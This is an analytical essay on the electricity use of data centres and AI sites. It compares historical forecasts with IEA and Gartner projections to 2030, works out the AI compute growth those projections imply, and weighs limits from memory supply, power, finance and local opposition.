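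In Andrae and Edler's worst case, data centres would use 13% of the world's electricity in 2030. They called this "exorbitant, however not totally unrealistic" and thought economics would probably prevent it. Consumption would have to grow by 75% a year from the IEA's 485 TWh in 2025 to reach that level. Data Center Dynamics' *Episode 3 Anders Andrae Huawei Technologies* notes that Andrae has since lowered his forecasts, though people still quote the old ones. The best case may be about right, since it needs growth of only 19% a year from 2025. If so, it will be because of the spread of AI accelerators, which the formula did not include.

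### Growth returns in the United States

LBNL's researchers, by contrast, underestimated electricity use. Their 2016 report projected flat US consumption through 2020 if trends continued, but LBNL's later estimates for 2018 to 2020 are higher than every scenario in that report. In their 2018 article, Shehabi and colleagues left out any effect of GPUs on server power, because only about 5% of the servers shipped worldwide in 2016 contained one.

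US data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, according to LBNL's 2024 report. Smith and colleagues estimate 192 TWh for 2024, which is 14% above their own figure for 2023, itself slightly lower than LBNL's.

Accelerated servers caused more than half of the increase. Their consumption rose from under 2 TWh in 2017 to over 40 TWh in 2023. But consumption by conventional servers also rose, from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh in 2023. Including a proportional share of cooling, storage and networks, conventional computing's consumption grew from about 60 to 105 TWh over the same period, or 6% a year. The plateau would therefore have ended even without AI, though growth would have been much slower.

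Electricity use was a better guide to the growth of AI compute from 2017 to 2023 than it had been to the growth of computing in the 2010s. Accelerated servers used over 20 times as much electricity in 2023 as in 2017. Even if the efficiency of all accelerators in use had improved as fast as that of the leading chips, by 40% a year, it would have risen only 7.5-fold over the same period. Most of the growth in AI compute therefore came from running more hardware, which increased electricity use.

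### Which savings remain for AI sites

AI sites cannot repeat most of the electricity savings of the 2010s. The table compares data centres of that decade with AI sites, using LBNL's assumptions for AI servers.

| Source of savings | US data centres in the 2010s | AI sites | Further gain in work per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling and power equipment | PUE fell from 1.9 to 1.51 | PUE of 1.145 in 2024 | At most 15% |
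| Utilisation in training | Not applicable | 80% | 7% at full utilisation |
| Utilisation in inference | Average for all servers rose from 14% to 28% | 20% by 2030 | 67% if it reached 50% |
| Idle power | Fell from 60% to 40% of maximum | 29% of maximum | 36% for inference if halved |
| Move to large sites | Major source of savings | Mostly complete | Little |

(The gains from utilisation and idle power overlap, because a busier server spends less time idling.)

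Training keeps AI servers busy, but inference often leaves them underused, and Smith and colleagues expect inference to take about 80% of AI servers' power by 2030. If operators raised the utilisation of inference servers from 20% to 50%, AI servers could do the same work with about a third less electricity. That would be hard while companies keep enough servers for the busiest hour, though operators could fill the quiet hours with training or other work that can wait.

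A one-time saving of a third would offset less than one year of growth at the IEA's 2025 rate of 50%. Lasting savings have to come from better chips, and chips are still improving. Efficiency that doubles every 2.6 years rises by about 31% a year, which is within the 20–33% range for AI chips in use in recent years. Efficiency doubled every 1.6 years before 2000, according to Koomey and Masanet.

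### Could electricity use level off again?

The best historical argument for another plateau is that the last one followed a period of rapid growth. US data-centre consumption nearly doubled between 2000 and 2005, from 29 to 56 TWh. Growth then slowed to 24% over the next five years, partly because of the 2008 recession, and almost stopped after 2010. Koomey and Masanet believe the rapid growth prompted the industry to focus on efficiency, and they see the same pattern in AI. Early in the boom, companies bought whatever chips they could get, but shortages have since given them a reason to use computing more efficiently. They add that today's technology is far from its physical limits, and that specialised chips and better software could bring large gains. Demand could also slow if businesses do not earn enough from AI.

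In February 2020, however, Masanet was already warning of "a possible sharp rise in energy use later this decade" (Northwestern University, *Data centers use less energy than you think*, 2020). His group thought the remaining efficiency gains could absorb one more doubling of demand. AI compute has since more than doubled every year.

The difference in growth rates is the strongest evidence against a plateau. Between 2010 and 2018, the number of compute instances grew by 26% a year, but electricity use per instance fell by 20% a year, which offset nearly all of that growth. According to Epoch AI's latest figure, AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. To keep electricity use flat at that pace, computing per kilowatt-hour would have to rise by 160% a year.

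Developers have also tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models. Some people cite the Jevons paradox, the idea that greater efficiency leads to greater total consumption. Koomey and Masanet reject that explanation for AI and argue that demand is rising because a new technology is spreading quickly. Under either explanation, efficiency alone has not held consumption down, and Smith and colleagues conclude that growing demand for computing has more than offset the gains from each new generation of hardware.

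AI electricity use is therefore unlikely to level off unless growth in AI compute slows sharply. If the energy efficiency of chips in use keeps improving by 20–33% a year and operators run them as they do now, flat electricity use would mean that compute was still growing at the same rate, doubling every two and a half to four years.

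## Projections to 2030 and the compute growth they imply

The IEA and Gartner both expect data centres' electricity use to keep growing through 2030. In the IEA's Base Case, total use roughly doubles, from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030. Use at AI-focused sites more than triples over the same period, from about 150 to 465 TWh, or about half of the 2030 total.

At 950 TWh, data centres would still use only 2.8% of the world's electricity in 2030. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA forecasts world consumption of 33,600 TWh that year. Spencer and Singh expect data centres to account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in world demand up to 2030.

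### The IEA's four cases

In the Base Case, data centres use 945 TWh in 2030, before rounding. This case accounts for both booming investment and the physical and financial limits on growth. In the Lift-Off Case, they use 1,008 TWh because people adopt AI faster, manufacturers make more chips and energy equipment, and new sites get grid connections sooner.

The other two cases are lower, at 833 and 868 TWh. In the Headwinds Case, people adopt AI more slowly, companies invest less because they struggle to earn money from it, and local constraints delay new sites. In the High Efficiency Case, demand for AI services grows as in the Base Case, but developers use smaller models where those are good enough, make all models more efficient, and may move some computing onto phones and other devices. Electricity use in 2030 is almost the same in these two cases, although people use much more AI in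 the High Efficiency Case.

The highest projection has changed most since 2025. In the Lift-Off Case of the IEA's first report, consumption tripled by 2030, which would be about 1,250 TWh. The new Lift-Off figure is a fifth lower and only 7% above the Base Case. Spencer and Singh explain that equipment shortages and local opposition have made very fast growth less likely in the next few years.

The four cases now range from 12% below the Base Case to 7% above it, which is narrower than the real uncertainty. Changing only uncertain inputs such as idle power and server lifetime in LBNL's US model gave a range of 20% below to 30% above for the same year. The IEA's cases vary the demand for AI and the supply of equipment, but seem to keep most of those inputs fixed. Forecasts made in 2015 for data centres in 2018, only three years ahead, were wrong by a factor of three or more.

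### The outlook of November 2026

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, changed these figures only slightly. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) and Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) both give about 1,000 TWh for 2030. That is some 5% above the Base Case, though part of the difference may be rounding.

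The 1,000 TWh figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, a projection for the whole energy system. According to *IEA*, a Carbon Brief article on the Outlook (Evans, 2026), the scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. It does not exactly match any of the four data-centre cases.

News reports differ on how much of the growth comes from AI. Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of a Guardian article, gives 350 TWh a year as the increase at AI data centres by 2030. Kommersant's *МЭА* (2026) gives that figure as the increase for all data centres. That would bring the total to only 835 TWh, well short of doubling, so the Greek version is more likely to be right. AI-focused sites would then use about 500 TWh in 2030, or 3.3 times as much as in 2025, compared with 3.1 times in the Base Case.

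### Gartner's higher forecast

Gartner expects data centres to use more than 1,200 TWh in 2030, over a quarter more than in the IEA's Base Case. Its estimate for 2025 is lower than the IEA's, so the whole difference comes from faster growth. Gartner projects 702 TWh in 2027, while steady growth in the Base Case would give about 635 TWh. From 2027 to 2030, Gartner's figures imply growth of about 20% a year, compared with 14% in the Base Case.

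AI servers are the most likely reason. Gartner forecasts that they will use 83 TWh more electricity in 2027 than in 2026. If they average 40% of their rated power, as in LBNL's model, that increase requires 24 GW of additional servers, not counting replacements. Analysts think memory production can support 25 GW a year through 2027, so Gartner's forecast leaves almost no room for delays unless the servers average a higher share of their rated power than LBNL assumes. The IEA expects shortages to limit growth.

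If all of Gartner's additional 250 TWh went to AI-focused sites, those sites would use about 715 TWh in 2030, 4.8 times their use in 2025.

### Converting the Base Case into compute

Multiplying the growth in AI electricity use by five years of efficiency gains, at 30% or 40% a year, gives a first estimate of compute growth:

Low estimate = 3.1 × 3.7 = 11

High estimate = 3.1 × 5.4 = 17

The energy efficiency of all AI chips in use has probably improved by 20–33% a year. If that continues, AI compute would be 8 to 13 times as large in 2030 as in 2025. A higher estimate of 11 to 17 times assumes efficiency gains of 30–40% a year, a rate that describes only the best new chips.

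The implied growth in compute depends more on the efficiency assumption than on the choice of IEA case. If AI-focused sites accounted for all the differences between the four cases, their electricity use in 2030 would be between 2.4 and 3.5 times its 2025 level. Five years of efficiency gains could multiply the compute done per unit of electricity by anywhere from 2.5 to 5.4.

The IEA's projected server additions allow a check. In the Base Case, they reach around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, not counting cooling. The report does not give yearly additions between 2025 and 2030, so the table compares two possible paths. In one, additions rise steadily from roughly 11 GW in 2025, the level that Epoch AI's chip count implies, to 20 GW in 2030. In the other, they are 20 GW every year from 2026.

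| | Additions rise steadily to 20 GW | 20 GW every year |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers in use at the end of 2030 (GW) | 80 | 100 |
| Average load needed to use 465 TWh | 52% | 41% |
| AI compute at the end of 2030 (million H100-equivalents) | 165–290 | 200–340 |
| Multiple of compute at the end of 2025 | 8–15 | 10–17 |

Both paths assume that servers last five years and that networks and efficient cooling add 29% to the servers' electricity use. New chips start at about 1.1 H100-equivalents per kilowatt of server power in 2025 (1.7 per kilowatt for the chips alone) and improve by 20–40% a year.

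The 465 TWh is consistent with 20 GW a year. The servers need an average load of 41% on the faster path, almost exactly what LBNL's assumptions imply, and 52% on the slower path, which is possible if operators keep their machines busier. The compute estimates are also close to those from the simple multiplication, so a plausible range for the Base Case is 8 to 17 times the compute of 2025, or growth of 52–76% a year.

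Companies may already be adding servers at the rate the Base Case projects for 2030. Epoch AI's latest growth rate implies that the world's stock of AI compute rose by about 26 million H100-equivalents in the year to September 2026. If the new chips provided 1.7–2 H100-equivalents per kilowatt of rated chip power, the chips had a total rated power of 13–15 GW, and their servers had a total of 20–23 GW.

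### What would have to slow

AI compute recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Five years at that rate would multiply it by 119, from about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 2.4 billion at the end of 2030. The next table shows what this would require at an average load of 40%, under the generous assumption that every chip in use in 2030 is as efficient as the newest ones.

| | Base Case | Recent growth continued |
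|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI compute, 2025–2030 | 8–17 times | 119 times |
| AI servers in use at the end of 2030 (GW) | 80–100 | 400–860 |
| AI servers added in 2030 (GW) | 20 | 250–530 |
| Electricity use of AI sites (TWh a year) | 465 | 1,800–3,900 |

If growth continued at the recent rate to 2030, AI sites would use 5–12% of the world's electricity. In 2030 alone, manufacturers would have to deliver at least ten times as many gigawatts of AI servers as memory production can now support in a year. Such growth is therefore very unlikely, even if the Base Case turns out to be too low.

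The Base Case could come true even if chips keep improving at their current rate. Better efficiency probably accounts for a factor of 1.2 to 1.33 in the recent 2.6-fold growth, and the remaining factor of about two comes from companies running more gigawatts of chips. Growth in the rated power of the AI servers in use would have to slow from doubling each year to an average of 35–41% a year to 2030.

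This slowdown could happen even if sales held steady. If companies added 20 GW of servers every year, the total in use would roughly double in 2026, from about 18 GW at the end of 2025, and grow by half in 2027. By 2030, most of the new servers would replace retired ones, and the total would grow by only about a tenth.

Sales of compute would keep rising on this path, because each gigawatt would power more efficient chips. If efficiency improved by 20–33% a year, companies would buy 55–93 million H100-equivalents in 2030, compared with about 13 million in 2025. Sales would therefore grow 33–48% a year, much slower than the recent rate of about 2.5-fold a year.

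### Why the projection is not independent evidence

The IEA's projection for AI depends most on how many accelerators manufacturers will ship. In the Base Case, annual shipments rise by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030, in line with projections from the market research firm Omdia.

Using the Base Case to predict compute is therefore circular. The IEA's modellers convert a forecast of chips into terawatt-hours, and an analyst who multiplies those by hardware efficiency converts them back into chips. If Omdia's chip forecast is 30% too high, the electricity and compute estimates will both be too high, so their agreement is not evidence that either is correct.

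A direct calculation needs fewer assumptions:

Growth in compute sold per year = growth in accelerators shipped × growth in compute per accelerator

If the average accelerator became 2.5 to 5.4 times as fast by 2030 while drawing the same power, annual sales of compute would grow by a factor of 5.5 to 12. This result depends on what Omdia counts as an accelerator, because two small chips may have the same total performance as one large chip, and manufacturers have been moving towards larger ones. Idle power and cooling do not affect the result.

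The 20 GW figure suggests that the projection includes little growth in power per accelerator. If power per accelerator stayed constant, dividing the 20 GW of shipments in 2030 by 2.2 would give about 9 GW in 2025, and Epoch AI's count implies 10–12 GW for that year. Yet the power of Nvidia's chips rose from 700 W to as much as 1,400 W in about three years. Either the projected shipments include many smaller chips, or the IEA's gigawatt figure is low.

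Electricity use rises more than shipments, 3.1-fold compared with 2.2-fold, because it depends on all the servers in use. In 2025, many of those servers dated from earlier years, when companies bought far fewer. By 2030, servers from five years of large purchases would be running at once.

The Base Case contains some outside evidence. Spencer and Singh considered whether power companies, equipment makers and investors could support the shipments, and concluded that they could. Their judgement makes the chip forecast more credible, since an energy agency knows more about turbines and grids than a market research firm does. But they assessed only whether the growth is feasible, and sales could still be lower if demand for AI disappoints.

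### Memory and other chip supplies

Memory is the tightest limit on AI servers up to 2027. High-bandwidth memory takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Spencer and Singh report that memory stocks fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to around three weeks' in late 2025. Manufacturers are building new factories, but each takes about two years to start production, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

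The limit of 25 GW a year would allow slightly faster growth than the Base Case. Five years at that rate would put 125 GW of AI servers in use by the end of 2030. At the same 41% load, their sites would use about 580 TWh, compared with 465 TWh in the Base Case. That increase is nearly twice the difference between the Base and Lift-Off Cases.

War in the Middle East has also put chip factories' helium supply at risk. The factories need helium to cool their equipment and keep it free of contamination, and no other gas works as well for advanced chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the conflict damaged its plants and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. South Korea and Taiwan, which make most advanced chips, had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. Spencer and Singh report that manufacturers have so far kept production going with stocks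 and other suppliers.

### Power for the sites

A year's output of 25 GW of AI servers needs about 40 GW of site capacity, using Epoch AI's factors for networks, cooling and losses. Finding that much new power every year would be difficult. Grid connections and gas turbines often take five years or more, so most of the power for 2030 has to come from projects already under way or places with spare capacity.

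Some developers are building their own gas-fired plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of such plants to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A site without a grid connection needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, because generators fail and AI power demand changes quickly. If the 15–27 GW is the capacity of the generators, they could supply only 9–21 GW of demand, between a quarter and half of what the AI servers produced in a single year would need.

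Developers of these plants also compete with other buyers for the same turbines. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and Skai.gr reports plans for about 180 GW of new gas plants in the United States. Nuclear power will contribute little before 2030. Data-centre companies had agreements linked to 45 GW of small modular reactors by the end of 2025, up from 25 GW a year earlier, but the first of these reactors should start around 2030.

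Grid operators could provide some capacity sooner by offering "non-firm" connections. A data centre with such a connection agrees to cut its electricity use when the grid is short of power, so the operator doesn't have to finish every upgrade before connecting it. This would let companies run more chips by 2030, at a slightly lower capacity factor.

### Finance

The Base Case requires $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, or an average of $780 billion a year. That is 38% more than the $565 billion invested in data centres in 2025, an Outlook figure reported in 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026). It is only 9% more than the $715 billion that large cloud and AI infrastructure companies plan to spend in 2026. Some of that $715 billion will go to things other than data centres, but the comparison suggests that annual spending would barely grow after 2026.

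The IEA's investment figure of $3.9 trillion may be too low for its own projection. At $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, it would pay for 78–98 GW of the most advanced AI sites. Even the slower path in the table above needs about 130 GW of site capacity for its 80 GW of servers. The investment figure and the projection are compatible if most sites cost less than the most advanced ones, or if companies put many of the new servers into existing buildings.

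Companies can no longer pay for this growth entirely from their earnings. Planned spending for 2026 will take almost all the cash the largest cloud companies generate, and AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. Investors have become more cautious. The market value of newer AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave rose by 110% between March and October 2025, but by February 2026 it had fallen almost back to where it started.

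A loss of investor confidence could slow data centre construction within about a year, whereas a new power station would take much longer to speed it up. Spencer and Singh therefore treat financial markets as a major influence on electricity use. Growth at the main AI providers is also evidence of real demand. They reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in the year before the IEA's report.

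### Local opposition

Opponents blocked or delayed 20 US data-centre projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. That money would build about 2 GW of capacity at the cost per gigawatt of a cutting-edge site. CNBC counted 41 local measures about data centres on which Americans in 10 states voted on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against the data centres on nearly all of the measures.

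Opposition to a data centre in one town affects the world total less than a memory shortage does, because the developer can take the chips elsewhere. Many governments still want data centres. At least 37 US states offered tax incentives for them in late 2025, and the European Commission wants to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years. Opposition would matter more if it spread to most of the places with spare grid capacity, since a developer who moves may have to join another queue for a grid connection.

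National governments can also change their policies. Senior Chinese officials, including the president, have warned against investing too much in data centres, and developers there have cancelled many projects.

### When power predicts compute

Power capacity is a good predictor of compute when power is the scarcest input. If companies have more chips than they can power, each new gigawatt lets them run another gigawatt of chips, so forecasts of new substations and turbines can be used to predict how much compute will be running.

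When chips are scarcer than electricity, the supply of chips determines how much electricity data centres use. Another power station would not add computing, because there would be no servers to connect to it. A forecaster would learn more about compute growth from orders for memory and chip packaging, and could then calculate electricity use from that growth.

Whether chips or power is scarcer also affects how quickly the efficiency of the chips in use improves. A company short of chips keeps its old ones running, while one short of power has a reason to replace them early. For example, replacing H100s with GB200 racks provides about 75% more compute from the same IT power. If power becomes the main limit, compute could grow faster than past trends in fleet efficiency suggest, while electricity use grows more slowly.

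Chips will probably be the main limit on the world's total AI compute through 2027, and power could become the main limit after that. Memory factories take about two years to build, while grid connections often take more than five, so companies can end a chip shortage sooner than a power shortage. The limit also differs between companies and regions. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive was already complaining that the company had chips it could not power, while other companies could not buy enough chips. Some regions will have spare power when others have none.

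The IEA's Base Case is weaker evidence about compute in 2027 than in 2030, because its 2027 figure mainly reflects a forecast of chip shipments. By 2030, power limits may determine how many of the available chips can run, so the IEA's knowledge of the energy system becomes more relevant.

### Why announced projects are a poor guide

Requests for grid connections have grown far faster than electricity use. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, publishes its queue of "large loads", meaning big new customers. In December 2024, about three-quarters of the capacity in the queue was for data centres.

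| Date | Large loads waiting for a connection in Texas (GW) |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 63 |
| April 2025 | 130 |
| January 2026 | Over 230 |

The queue to connect to the Texas grid grew almost fourfold in 13 months, while electricity use at all US data centres grew by 22% in 2025. Peak demand in Texas has never exceeded 85 GW, and connecting everyone in the queue would nearly quadruple it.

There would also be too few computers to fill the sites. If data centres still account for three-quarters of the Texas queue, their requests total about 173 GW, one and a half times the capacity of the world's data centres in 2025. With memory supply limiting production to 25 GW of servers a year, filling them would take the world's entire output of AI servers for more than four years.

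Queues can grow this large because an application costs little compared with a data centre. A developer can apply in several places and build in only one, or ask for more power than the site will need in its first years. Long waits also give companies a reason to apply before they have customers or finance. Grid operators have responded by asking for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready. If these rules remove speculative applications, a queue could shrink even as construction speeds up.

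The Texas queue also held 225 GW of proposed wind and solar farms and 57 GW of gas projects, double the gas total in April 2025. Many of these projects will never be built, so they can't be counted on to supply the data centres.

Other countries also have more proposed data centres than they could power. In Britain, 140 proposals could need 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. In the Middle East, planned gigawatt-scale sites have about ten times the capacity of all the region's existing data centres, so a single cancellation could change the regional forecast.

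Forecasters who start from construction projects, as EPRI does for the United States, have to assume what share of the projects companies will complete and how fully they will use the completed ones. For a queue like the one in Texas, those assumptions affect the forecast more than the size of the queue does.

Signs of physical work are more informative. Satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building at about a fifth of the planned US projects with their own gas-fired power. The IEA now uses such images to follow 93 large AI sites, and 金融界 reports that fewer than 100 AI projects would together need 50 GW. Those sites could hold about 31 GW of AI servers, roughly a year and a half of additions at the Base Case's 2030 rate. Manufacturers could supply that many servers, but not enough to fill the Texas queue.

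### After 2030

The range of projections widens greatly after 2030. In the IEA's 2025 report, the four cases for all data centres in 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 TWh. The IEA now thinks consumption could exceed its upper case if manufacturers overcome the shortages and people use agents and other energy-intensive kinds of AI much more.

The result depends heavily on how many servers companies add each year. If they kept adding 20 GW a year and retired servers after five years, the capacity in use would level off at 100 GW. AI sites would keep using about 465 TWh a year, and compute would grow only as fast as hardware efficiency. If companies added 40 GW a year from 2031, AI servers in use would reach 200 GW by the end of 2035. At the same load, their sites would use about 930 TWh a year, nearly as much as all data centres use in 2030 in the Base Case.
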